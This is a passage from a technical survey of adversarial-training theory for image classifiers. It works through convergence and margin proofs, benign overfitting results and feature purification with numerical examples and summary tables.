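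Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the effect of width depends on how strongly training penalises predictions that change under attack. With the same penalty, wider networks classified unattacked images better, but the attack changed their predictions more often, so robust accuracy could fall. Increasing the penalty along with the width let the wider networks realise their advantage. An experiment that varies only the width may therefore understate the benefit of extra capacity.

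*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Its robust CIFAR-10 models correctly classify 82% to 94% of unattacked test images, and 27% to 64% at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs no tuning. The comparison with ordinary networks shows that adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unattacked images even when the architecture is fixed.

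The top of that range is not a record, because Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had already reached about 74% under the same attack, 3 percentage points above the previous best. Their largest network, a WideResNet with 94 layers, has about 366 million parameters, more than twice nd for the original CIFAR-10 training set, yet it still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked test images. This comparison doesn't show that the network is large enough, though, because they also trained on many synthetic images, and counting those makes nd much larger than the number of parameters.

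One study fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. According to these formulas, robust accuracy grows slowly with scale and levels off at about 90%. Earlier networks used more computation than their robustness required, so some of the improvement came from dividing the same resources better between network size and data.

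In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people adversarial images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. They attribute the limit to attacks that change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. More parameters or data would not remove this part of the error. The capacity theorems don't cover it because they assume that a perfectly robust classifier exists.

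## Convergence proofs that let weights move far from initialisation

The regret argument holds only while the network stays almost linear in its weights. If the weights may move far, the proof needs another guarantee that gradient steps make progress. In most of the proofs below, that guarantee comes from the data, which ensure that one fixed direction in weight space improves the output on the attacked training inputs whatever the current weights are.

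Letting weights move far from initialisation takes stronger assumptions about the data. The earlier existence proof assumes γ-separability, which only requires training inputs to lie some distance apart. Most of the proofs in this section require a hyperplane that still separates the two classes after the attack perturbs the inputs.

### Linear classifiers under attack

A linear classifier f(x) = w·x is the simplest case, because its worst attack has a formula. An attacker who can move an input by ρ does the most damage by moving it straight towards the decision boundary, which lowers y_i w·x_i by ρ‖w‖. With the exponential loss, the robust training loss is

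L_rob(w) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−y_i w·x_i + ρ‖w‖)

If w classifies x_i correctly, the distance from x_i to the boundary is y_i w·x_i/‖w‖. The *margin* of w is the smallest of these distances over the training set. Let M be the largest margin any w achieves, and let u be the unit vector that achieves it.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that when ρ > M, the robust loss has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary training loss with a penalty on the size of w. When ρ < M, the robust loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only as w grows without limit.

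Their proof for ρ < M rests on a short inequality. The negative gradient of the robust loss is the average of exp(−y_i w·x̃_i) y_i x̃_i over the training set, where x̃_i is the attacked input. By the definition of M, y_i x_i·u is at least M, and the attack can lower it by at most ρ. Therefore

−∇L_rob(w)·u ≥ (M − ρ) L_rob(w)

for every w. Each step moves the weights along u by an amount proportional to the current loss. This also keeps w away from the origin, where the term ρ‖w‖ has a kink.

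The robust loss then falls at a rate of order ln²t/(ηt(M − ρ)²). This form comes from a comparison like the one in the regret bound. The classifier w* = u·ln(t)/(M − ρ) has a robust loss of at most 1/t and lies at distance D = ln(t)/(M − ρ) from zero. Gradient descent on a convex loss with small steps reaches a loss within about D²/(2ηt) of that classifier's loss. With M = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, the largest step size the theorem allows and a constant of 1, the bound drops below 0.1 after about 6 million steps. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) gives the same ln²t/t rate for logistic regression.

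### From low loss to a wide margin

For a linear classifier, a low robust loss also guarantees a wide margin. If L_rob(w) is below 1/n, every term in the sum is below 1, so y_i w·x_i exceeds ρ‖w‖ for every example and the margin exceeds ρ. Training with a radius just below M therefore gives the classifier a margin close to the best possible.

Suppose ρ = M − Δ. By the rate above, the loss falls below 1/n after about n/(ηΔ²) steps, ignoring logarithms, so halving the shortfall Δ roughly quadruples the number of steps. Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the direction of w, which approaches u at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithms, if the radius is chosen to suit the number of steps T.

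Ordinary gradient descent on the same data also approaches u, but the error shrinks only like 1/ln T. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to 10^12. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* draws the same contrast between polynomially and exponentially many steps. It also shows that attacks alone are not enough for the speed-up, because adversarial training with arbitrary update rules can be slow too.

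The fast rate requires some knowledge of M. Training with a radius well below M guarantees only a margin larger than that radius, and a low loss is impossible if the radius exceeds M.

### Attacks on every coordinate and large steps

Attacks on images usually limit how much each pixel can change rather than the total distance. If every coordinate may change by up to ρ, the worst attack lowers y_i w·x_i by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. A classifier's *robust margin* is its margin over all allowed attacked inputs, and the direction that maximises it can differ from u.

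Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give an example with inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and ρ = 1/4. The boundary passes through the origin. Without an attack, the best direction is (2, 1) rescaled to unit length. With the attack, it is (1, 0), about 27 degrees away, because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first input to zero.

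They prove that, for logistic regression under this attack, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. Li and colleagues had needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. The new proof also improves the convergence rate from 1/√(ln t) to ln ln t/ln t, which the example above shows is the best possible.

The example shows where the rate comes from. Let a and b be the two weights. The attacked loss on the first input depends only on a, and the attacked loss on the second is e^(−b/4) times as large. Only the second input increases b, and its effect shrinks as b grows, so after t steps a grows like 4 ln t and b like 4 ln ln t. The ratio b/a, which measures the error in direction, is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after 10^12.

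In ordinary logistic regression, Wu and colleagues showed that large steps make the loss oscillate at first and then fall steadily, and that a step size proportional to the number of steps T brings it down to order 1/T². Feng and Paudice show that both properties can fail under attack. For every T > 64/ρ, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on ρ, whatever constant step size is used. If training continues indefinitely on this dataset, the loss increases infinitely often.

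The dataset is a single input whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ coordinates all equal 1/(4T²), which is small enough for the attacker to erase. The best classifier gives these small coordinates zero weight. But the first gradient step makes their weights slightly positive, and the penalty on absolute weights then pushes them back past zero, so they keep oscillating. Over T steps of size η, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the attacked output, while with large steps the small coordinates together lower it by at least about ηρT²/2. For T = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the first coordinate adds at most 4,000η and the small ones subtract at least about 50,000η. A step size below 1/T avoids this problem, but then the attacked output never exceeds 4, which also keeps the loss above a constant.

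This is consistent with the convergence result, because the loss falls like 1/t up to logarithms on any fixed dataset, but no single rate covers all datasets. The hard dataset is also very high-dimensional. Since T must exceed 64/ρ and ρ is below 2, the smallest dimension the theorem covers is about 19 million, and for ρ = 0.1 it is nearly 3 × 10^12. For attacks of limited Euclidean length, Li and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the dimension. The penalty for those attacks is smooth away from the origin, while the penalty on absolute weights has a kink wherever any weight crosses zero.

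Feng and Paudice also ran full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of network, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, and measured *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, the level above which gradient descent becomes unstable, and then hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose and then drifted downwards. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations, sharpness followed the ordinary pattern, so the changing inputs alone don't explain the difference. A lazily trained network would show little change in curvature.

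### A descent direction for a two-layer network

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) extends the linear argument to two-layer networks of any width. The networks use the leaky ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1, so an inactive neuron still passes on a fraction α of its input. The output weights a_s are fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. Each training step uses one fresh example. Inputs have length at most 1, and some unit vector v satisfies y v·x ≥ M for every possible example, with ρ < M.

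In the lazy-training proofs, progress depends on the kernel matrix or a nearby comparison network, so most neurons must keep their initial on/off states.

Mianjy and Arora's setting supplies a direction directly. Let V be the set of weights in which neuron s has the weight vector v/√m if a_s is positive and −v/√m if it is negative. Write g = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x̃; W))), which is close to 0 when the network is confidently right on the attacked input and above 1/2 when it is wrong. For the logistic loss, the component of the negative gradient along V is

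g × (1/m) Σ_s σ′(w_s·x̃) × (y v·x̃)

Every slope σ′ is at least α, and y v·x̃ is at least M − ρ, so this component is at least gα(M − ρ). This bound holds however often neurons switch on and off, because switching changes the size of a neuron's contribution but not its sign.

With plain ReLU, α is zero and the bound becomes useless, since all the neurons could be off at the attacked input.

The rest of the proof follows the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classifiers. After T steps, the weights have moved along V by at least ηα(M − ρ) times the sum of the values of g. Meanwhile, each step increases the squared length of the weights by at most 3η. Part of this increase is proportional to g·y f(x̃; W), which is never large, because g is tiny whenever the output is large and correct. The weights can't have moved farther along V than their total length allows,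 so if the initial weights are small,

average of g ≤ √3 / (α(M − ρ)√(ηT))

Confident mistakes on many attacked inputs would make the left side large, so mistakes must become rare. The width m no longer appears in the bound.

For M = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, their full theorem guarantees an error of at most 10% (in a weaker sense than usual, explained below) after about 45 million steps, whether the network has ten neurons or a billion. During those steps the weights may grow to a length of about 11,000. The lazy-training theorem for two-layer ReLU networks requires a width that is a 26,000-digit number, even for well-separated data, although it doesn't assume a separating hyperplane.

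That assumption is the main limitation, because a linear classifier would already solve the task. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge this but say that, as far as they know, nobody had proved that neural networks can learn robustly even in such simple cases.

### A guarantee for PGD

The perceptron argument works for any attack that stays within the perturbation balls. Like the regret bound, it therefore guarantees little if the attack is weak. Mianjy and Arora address this by slightly changing the objective that PGD maximises and proving that PGD then finds nearly the strongest attack.

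The usual attack raises the loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x; W). The slope of this loss is close to zero when z is large, which is where the attack must lower z the most to cause a misclassification. The modified attack instead raises the *reflected loss*, −ln(1 + e^z), whose slope is steep when z is large. At z = 5, the slopes have magnitudes 0.007 and 0.993. Both losses fall as z rises, so the same input in the ball maximises both, but gradient steps on the reflected loss approach it much faster. In binary classification, an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates takes identical steps under either loss. In the experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on test performance.

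With k steps of size at most 1/‖W‖², PGD reaches an input whose g satisfies

(g at the best attack) ≤ 2 × (g at the PGD attack) + 4ρ²/(step size × k)

The number of attack steps grows with ‖W‖², because larger weights require smaller steps. For ρ = 0.05, ‖W‖ = 100 and a target of 0.05 in the theorem, each attack needs about 4,000 steps.

The inequality holds only if the best attack pushes y f below −2ρ(1 − α), with the weights rescaled to length 1 so that the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1. This condition is needed because PGD follows the gradient at the current input, and neurons that change slope between that input and the best attack can make the gradient misleading by up to 2ρ(1 − α). The final guarantee therefore does not cover attacks that flip the label by a smaller margin.

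In the example, this threshold is −0.05. An ideal network with weights V outputs only 0.075 at the unattacked inputs closest to the boundary, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes up to two thirds that size. A corollary makes the threshold arbitrarily small by shrinking the output weights a_s, but this shrinks all the network's outputs by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same size relative to them. The threshold is zero only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

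### Fitting flipped labels and staying robust

Real training labels contain mistakes, so perfect separation is unrealistic. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove that adversarial training can fit these mistakes and still produce a network that is robust on new inputs. This is an example of *benign overfitting*, where a network reproduces noisy training labels exactly but has a test error close to the lowest possible.

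Each input is x = yμ + ξ, where y is the true label, μ is a fixed vector and ξ is random noise, such as a standard Gaussian. The recorded label is wrong with probability at most p. A two-layer network starts from tiny paired weights, so its initial output is zero. It trains on the logistic loss against the exact worst attack at every step except the first, which uses no attack.

Suppose n = 100, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖ = 25 and p = 0.1. Each noise vector is about 316 long, far longer than μ, and any two of them are nearly perpendicular. Training is almost linear at first, so the mechanism appears even in the linear classifier w = Σ_i y_i x_i, which is, up to scale, the result of one gradient step from zero.

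With 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, w has a component of 80μ. At a new input with label +1, this component contributes 80 × 625 = 50,000 to the output, with random variation of about 3,700, so the classifier is almost always right. At a training input with a wrong label, it moves the output 50,000 away from the recorded label. But w also contains a copy of that input, which contributes about 100,000 in favour of the recorded label, so the classifier fits the wrong label too. An attack of radius 10 can change any output by about 37,000, which isn't enough to reverse either prediction.

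The conditions of the theorem match this arithmetic. The dimension d has to exceed a constant times n‖μ‖², so that an input's own copy outweighs the shared signal, and also n² up to logarithms. The radius ρ may be as large as ‖μ‖ for the result on training inputs. For new inputs it has to be below about ‖μ‖²√(n/d), which is 19.8 in the example with constants of 1. Then the robust training loss falls below any chosen ε, the network labels every attacked training input as recorded, and the robust test error is at most

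p + 2·exp(−c(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ρ)²)

for constants c and C. No classifier can do better than p by much, and if ρ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, because the attacker can then move both class centres to the origin.

After the first step, the proof needs the gradient to keep pointing along μ even though the wrong labels push it the other way. With 10% wrong labels, the correct ones outweigh them as long as no example's g is nine or more times another's. Wang, Zhang and Arora prove that this ratio stays below a constant throughout training, and they need p to be small enough for that bound to suffice. They then compare progress along μ with the growth of the weights, much as in the perceptron argument.

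These proofs avoid tracking the loss from one step to the next, because the attack may jump to a different input and change the loss by an amount proportional to ‖W‖, which grows without limit. The same jump prevents the earlier proof for ordinary training from extending to adversarial training.

The theorem still requires a step size of at most order 1/d², which is 10^(−10) here, so reaching a loss of 0.1 takes on the order of 1.6 billion steps for a ReLU network.

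The experiments suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. The setting n = 100, d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and a radius of 0.5 violates the dimension condition, but a ReLU network's robust training loss still went to zero and its robust test error approached 10%, the rate of wrong labels. Robust accuracy was harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy. With the radius fixed at a tenth of ‖μ‖, doubling ‖μ‖ allowed the dimension to grow about 16-fold without losing ordinary accuracy, but only about 4-fold without losing robust accuracy.

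This result appears to contradict the one for wide kernel networks, where fitting noisy labels made the adversarial risk diverge because each perturbation ball contained many training inputs. Here, a new input is typically at a distance of about 450 from every training input, so an attacker with radius 10 can't move it close to a wrongly labelled one. Wang, Zhang and Arora also see no conflict between their theorem and the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured, since the theorem covers only one kind of data and a limited radius.

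### A simplified vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses *attention*, learned weights that determine how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small version with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. One patch of each input contains one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length ‖μ‖, depending on the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. The attacker may move every patch by up to ρ. The labels are all correct, so overfitting here means fitting the noise patches.

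When ρ is below about ‖μ‖/ln(d_h), where d_h is the hidden dimension of the attention layer, training resembles ordinary training and attention learns to favour the signal patch. For a larger ρ, up to order ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention updates, so the attention weights stay almost equal and the transformer behaves like a linear model that averages over patches. It can still become robust, but the signal must be stronger and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches. In both cases the robust test error is at most exp(−C(‖μ‖ − ρ)²/σ²), so the attack in effect reduces the signal strength by ρ. Once ρ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/4.

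The proof requires much larger dimensions than the experiments used. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires d_h to be about 5 million and d about 2 × 10^13 for 22 training examples, a target loss of 0.01 and a signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/(σ√d) of 1. The synthetic experiments used d_h = 128 and d = 1,024. Even so, the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio was roughly constant along the boundary between high and low robust accuracy, as predicted. The same pattern appeared on noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

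### A bound with no assumption about the data

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the data assumption. They study two-layer networks with a smooth activation, any initial weights and any set of allowed perturbations. They analyse how much the trained weights would change if one training example were different. If the weights would hardly change, the network has almost the same robust loss on an example whether or not it trained on it, so the robust test loss is close to the robust training loss.

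After T steps of size η, the weights differ by at most order

η√T + ηT/n + √(β₁ηT)

where β₁ is how far the attack may fall short of the worst loss in each ball. The first term comes from the kinks in the robust loss. Two nearly equal sets of weights can face attacks at different peaks and receive quite different gradients, so they may separate even when they see the same example. Smoothing the robust loss with a technique called the Moreau envelope removes this term.

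For training on one fresh example per step, the resulting guarantee looks familiar. Write L_test for the robust loss on new inputs. For any comparison network W, the lowest expected L_test along the run is at most

L_test(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(η(T + 1)) + η/2 + β₁

for inputs of length at most 1. This is the regret bound, but for new inputs and with the weakness of the attack included explicitly. With a fixed training set of n = 50,000, the corresponding result allows n² = 2.5 billion steps, and a comparison network at distance 10 then adds only about 0.002 to the loss, with constants set to 1.

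The bound doesn't show that a robust network W exists, so the assumption about the data is now effectively contained in the term L_test(W). The proof also still needs a width of order η²T². With the step size and number of steps that Gao and colleagues use for smooth two-layer networks, this is R⁴/ε², the same width they require. The gain is that training can start from any weights, including those of a network that already has useful features, as in the theory of feature purification. The comparison network then only has to be near that starting point.

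### Why a low loss can leave the margin short

In the linear case, a low robust loss forced a wide margin. Without an attack, the loss can become tiny long before the margin reaches its best value, and Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a nonlinear network. Their network has two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = σ(w_1 x + b_1) − σ(w_2 x + b_2)

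and two training inputs on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The margin is the distance from the decision threshold to the nearer input, so the best threshold is 0 and the best margin is 1. Training is ordinary gradient descent on the exponential loss.

Once both predictions are correct, each neuron eventually responds to only one of the inputs. The first neuron's weight and bias then grow by equal amounts at every step, and the second neuron's change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The threshold is

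x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. The margin therefore falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t for almost every initialisation that classifies both inputs correctly.

For example, if training starts with w_1 = 2, w_2 = −1, zero biases and a step size of 0.1, the numerator tends to 0.5. After a million steps the loss is about 10^(−5) and the margin about 0.96. After 10^12 steps the loss is about 10^(−11), but the margin has only reached 0.98. The threshold started at 0, the best possible value, and training moved it away.

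Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to do no better. Of 10,000 random initialisations, 2,368 reached a small training loss, and in more than 10% of these successful runs the rate's numerator settled at 1 or more. Coming within 0.01 of the best margin then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes roughly 10^43 steps. The slow rate matters less if a slightly smaller margin is enough. In the worked example, training reached 96% of the best margin within a million steps, and their explicit bound for moderate numbers of steps guarantees a shortfall of no more than about 1%.

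Adversarial training could avoid this problem. If the robust training loss, measured with the exponential loss, falls below 1/n, the margin must exceed ρ for nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. But the result for the two-neuron network covers only ordinary training, so it does not show that adversarial training reaches such a loss.

The table summarises the assumptions and guarantees.

| Work | Model | Data assumption | Width | Attack in training | Guarantee |
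|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | separable with margin above ρ | none | exact, limited distance | robust loss falls like ln²t/t; direction error like 1/√T if ρ suits T |
| Feng and Paudice | linear | separable after the attack | none | exact, limited change per coordinate | direction error falls like ln ln t/ln t for any constant step; no uniform rate for the loss |
| Mianjy and Arora | two-layer leaky ReLU | separable with margin above ρ | any | PGD on the reflected loss | few confident errors on new attacked inputs |
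| Wang, Zhang and Arora | two-layer, smooth or ReLU | two noisy clusters, some wrong labels, d above n² | order log n for ReLU | exact | robust training loss near 0; robust test error near the rate of wrong labels |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | simplified vision transformer | one signal patch, the rest noise | very large hidden dimension | exact | low robust training loss and test error for ρ up to order ‖μ‖ |
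| Zhang, Wang and Arora | two-layer, smooth | none | order η²T² | within β₁ of the worst loss | robust test loss near that of any good network close to the start |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | two ReLU neurons | two points on a line | 2 | none | margin shortfall of order 1/ln t |

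## How adversarial training changes learned features

Most of the proofs in the previous section measure progress along one fixed direction in weight space, which reveals little about what the hidden neurons learn. Other proofs write each neuron's weight vector as a sum of directions that are meaningful in the data, and track how each part grows or shrinks. This shows which part of a neuron an attack exploits and how adversarial training changes it, but it requires a detailed model of the data.

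### Sparse data and threshold neurons

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, build each input from d perpendicular unit vectors M_1, …, M_d, the features:

x = Σ_j z_j M_j + noise

Only about k of the d coefficients z_j are nonzero, with k below √d, and each nonzero coefficient is between 1/√k and 1 in absolute value. This is *sparse coding*, a common model of images, text and speech. The label y is the sign of Σ_j w*_j z_j, where the weights w*_j are all roughly the same size.

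Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 28, which is close to k = d^0.36 in their main theorems. Every w*_j is +1 or −1, the nonzero coefficients are ±0.19, and there is no noise. The sum Σ_j w*_j z_j is then typically about 1 in size. A linear classifier that computes this sum is always right on unattacked inputs. But an attacker who moves the input by ρ can change each of the 10,000 coefficients by ρ/100 and lower the output by 100ρ, so a step of 0.01 is enough to flip the label.

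A classifier that ignores every coefficient below half of 0.19 is much harder to fool, because only the 28 active terms respond to small changes. The best attack on those terms lowers the output by √28·ρ, so it needs a step of about 0.19. A ReLU network can implement such a threshold with biases. Allen-Zhu and Li study the two-layer network

f(x) = Σ_i [σ(w_i·x − b) − σ(−w_i·x − b)]

in which neuron i stays silent unless |w_i·x| exceeds b. The network has d^(1+c_0) neurons for a tiny constant c_0, so hardly more than one per input dimension. The weights start as small Gaussian random numbers and the output weights stay fixed. The training algorithm raises the bias b on a schedule instead of learning it, and adds a little random noise inside each neuron to smooth the ReLU.

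### One neuron through both phases

At initialisation, a neuron's coefficient along each feature is random, with typical size σ_0, and its weight vector has length 100σ_0. By chance, some neurons have one coefficient of about 4.3σ_0 that is slightly larger than all their others. The proof requires it to exceed the next largest by only about 0.25%.

The bias keeps a neuron inactive on most inputs, which favours the feature with a small lead in that neuron. Each gradient step then adds more of that feature until it dominates. Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket, and prove that every feature has at least one winning neuron. Accuracy stays near 50% during this phase. By the end of it, the neurons' on/off patterns are almost unrelated to the initial ones, so the linearised network no longer describes training.

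The loss then starts to fall, and a neuron that won feature j has, up to scale and constants, the weights

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{j′≠j} w*_j′ M_j′

The second part is the *dense mixture*, and a rough estimate explains its size. The gradient step along each feature is roughly the average of y times that feature's coefficient over the inputs that activate the neuron. Over all inputs, y correlates about equally with every coefficient. The neuron is off only when z_j is zero, so the inputs it excludes would have contributed nothing along M_j. Along any other feature, only the fraction k/d of inputs that activate the neuron contribute.

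In the example, the neuron has a coefficient of 0.0028 along each of the other 9,999 features. The dense part has length 0.28 and contributes about 7% of the neuron's squared length. On an ordinary input it changes w·x by about 0.003, compared with 0.19 for the signal. But if an attacker moves the input by ρ along the dense direction, w·x changes by 0.28ρ in all 28 active neurons at once, always against the label. The output falls by about 8ρ, so a step of 0.13 flips it. (This arithmetic lets an active neuron pass on w·x in full. Subtracting the bias would shrink the flipping distances before and after adversarial training by about the same factor.)

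| Stage | Along M_j | Along each other feature | Length of the dense part | Step that flips the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 4.3σ_0 | about σ_0 | 100σ_0 | not yet a classifier |
| After ordinary training | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| After adversarial training | 1 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.19 |

Ordinary training does not remove the mixture, which hardly affects the network's output on unattacked inputs. It also keeps adding to the mixture. The gradient's component along Σ_j w*_j M_j is an average, with nonnegative weights, of y·Σ_j w*_j z_j, and this product is never negative because y is the sign of the sum. Even a network that starts with pure features would pick up a dense mixture if ordinary training continued.

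An attack adds a perturbation of length ρ to the input, pointing against the label along the dense direction. A gradient step on the attacked input therefore subtracts from the mixture. By the same rough estimate, this effect is about ρ√d times as strong as the one that builds up the mixture, or 13 times for ρ = 0.13. Allen-Zhu and Li call the process *feature purification*. In their account, adversarial training mostly removes a small part of each existing feature, rather than learning new robust features or discarding old ones.

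### What the purification theorems guarantee

With ordinary training, the error on unattacked inputs goes to zero as d grows, while the robust error goes to 1 for any Euclidean radius of at least 1/k^(0.5+10c), where c is a small constant. This remains true with unlimited data and more than polynomially many steps, so overfitting isn't the cause. In the lazily trained networks discussed earlier, the vulnerability comes from the random initial weights, but here the attack direction depends only on the data, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

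Adversarial training then starts from this vulnerable network and runs for about k^(2+c)/η steps of size η. If it uses the fast gradient method, an attack that takes a single step to the edge of the ball, the robust error goes to zero against every perturbation of length up to 1/k^(0.5+c). Because of the structure of the data, this guarantee also covers attacks not used in training, unlike the lazy-regime guarantees. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length.

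The two radii differ by a factor of only k^(9c), which is 1.03 when c = 0.001 and k = 28. The theorem therefore guarantees the contrast between near-total failure and near-perfect robustness only for a narrow band of radii and large d. The number of training examples must also exceed an unspecified power of d.

Starting from an already trained network is unusual, but it lets the proof compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. In practice the choice makes little difference. A ResNet-34 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 reached 45.7% robust accuracy starting from random weights and 46.0% starting from weights produced by standard training.

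### Where the tangent kernel fails on the same data

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that learners without trained features can't be robust on this data. The linearised version of their network computes

p(x) = Σ_i (v_i·x) s_i(x)

where s_i(x) depends only on the random initial weights of neuron i, and training may choose the vectors v_i freely. They take the easiest case, with no noise and features along the coordinate axes, so that a linear classifier labels every unattacked input correctly.

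Their Theorem 5.6 states that for any width up to a fixed power of d, there is a constant c > 0 such that with k = d^c and an attack that may change every coordinate by 1/k^100, every function p has a robust error of at least about 1/2. (The printed theorem has k = 1/d^c, which would be less than 1, so d^c is presumably intended.) The bound holds for all choices of v_i, so no training method can avoid it. It also applies to polynomials of constant degree. By contrast, the adversarially trained network tolerates changes of about 1/k^1.75 per coordinate.

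In the linear example, an attacker who changes every coordinate by ρ shifts a sum over all 10,000 coordinates by 10,000ρ, but a sum over the 28 active ones by only 28ρ. The classifier that sums all coordinates therefore fails at ρ = 0.0001, and the one that sums only the active coordinates fails at about 0.036. Low-complexity functions can't set small coordinates to zero, so thousands of tiny changes add up.

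The separation applies only in enormous dimensions. Linear classifiers are polynomials of degree 1, and they fail only when ρ is at least about 1/d. For the bound to hold at ρ = 1/k^100, the input dimension d must therefore be at least about k^100, which is about 10^30 even for k = 2.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues proved that a robust network exists near initialisation. This is compatible with the lower bound, because their network is robust around n training inputs, while the bound concerns new inputs. Together, the two results show that a network near initialisation can have low robust training loss and still have robust test error no better than guessing.

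### Purification in image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea in deep networks with a ResNet-34 that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They froze its lower layers, re-randomised the upper ones, and trained those upper layers for 50 epochs without attacks, then for up to 50 more with attacks. The principle predicts that most neurons keep a correlation above roughly 0.8 with their ordinarily trained version but have one below about 0.2 with their random starting values, and they report measurements that support this. Robust accuracy was 0% after the ordinary phase, despite the robust lower layers, and above 42% after the adversarial phase.

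However, they stopped the adversarial phase as soon as accuracy matched the original network's, because longer training with weight decay can change individual neurons a lot, or even swap two of them. The high correlation was therefore measured at a favourable point in training.

They also found that reconstructing images takes fewer features when the features come from adversarially trained networks. For the first layer of AlexNet, an older image network, about 4% of the features were enough on average. Perturbations that fool ordinarily trained networks took more features to reconstruct than perturbations that fool robust ones. Both findings agree with the theory, but they don't show that images follow the sparse-coding model.

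For natural images, the weakest step is the claim that dense mixtures barely affect ordinary inputs. It assumes that the coefficients are independent and have random signs, so that they mostly cancel in the sum. A change in lighting could move many features together, and a dense mixture would then affect unattacked photographs too. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that images have much richer structure than sparsity. The proof also needs a fixed dictionary, which the later layers of a deeper network lack because their inputs change as earlier layers train.

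### Strong rare features and weak common ones

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a different data model, in which the robust and non-robust features are separate. Each input consists of patches, a few containing the class's robust feature u with strength α and many containing its non-robust feature v with strength β, plus Gaussian noise. In a photo of a cat, the robust patches might show the ears and the non-robust patches the fur texture. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ρ, where β < ρ < α, so it can erase v but not u.

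The network has two convolutional layers, a width of order a power of log d, and standard Gaussian initialisation. Its activation is cubic near zero and linear beyond that. The network can reach zero training loss using only u or only v, so the training dynamics determine which solution gradient descent finds.

A neuron's weights stay close to Au + Bv. Early in ordinary training, each coefficient grows at a rate proportional to its own square:

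- A grows at a rate of A² times the sum of α³ over the robust patches.
- B grows at a rate of B² times the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches.

In the simulation, one robust patch has α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches have β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If the robust coefficient A and the non-robust coefficient B both start at 0.01, B grows sharply after about 6.7 units of time, when A has only reached 0.021. The network then fits the labels, the gradient vanishes, and A stays small. The network's robust error goes to 1.

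Under adversarial training, the attack removes part of each feature. As B grows, the attack removes nearly all of v, so B stops growing. When ρ = 1.2, the attack can remove at most 60% of u, which leaves a factor of 0.4³ = 0.064 in the growth rate of A. A therefore keeps growing slowly and eventually overtakes B, and the robust error goes to zero. In the simulation, A overtook B at around epoch 150, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

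The sum for the non-robust feature v must be larger than the sum for the robust feature, even though each robust patch is stronger. This limits how much stronger a robust patch can be. If the robust feature were ten times as strong as the non-robust one, there would have to be more than 1,000 non-robust patches for each robust patch.

On real images, Li and Li measured how well networks classify inputs that contain only one type of feature. They created these inputs by matching an image's internal representation in a network trained either ordinarily or adversarially. The table gives accuracies in percent.

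| Dataset | Training | Unattacked test images | Attacked test images | Non-robust features only | Robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.41 | 94.43 | 39.49 | 69.19 |
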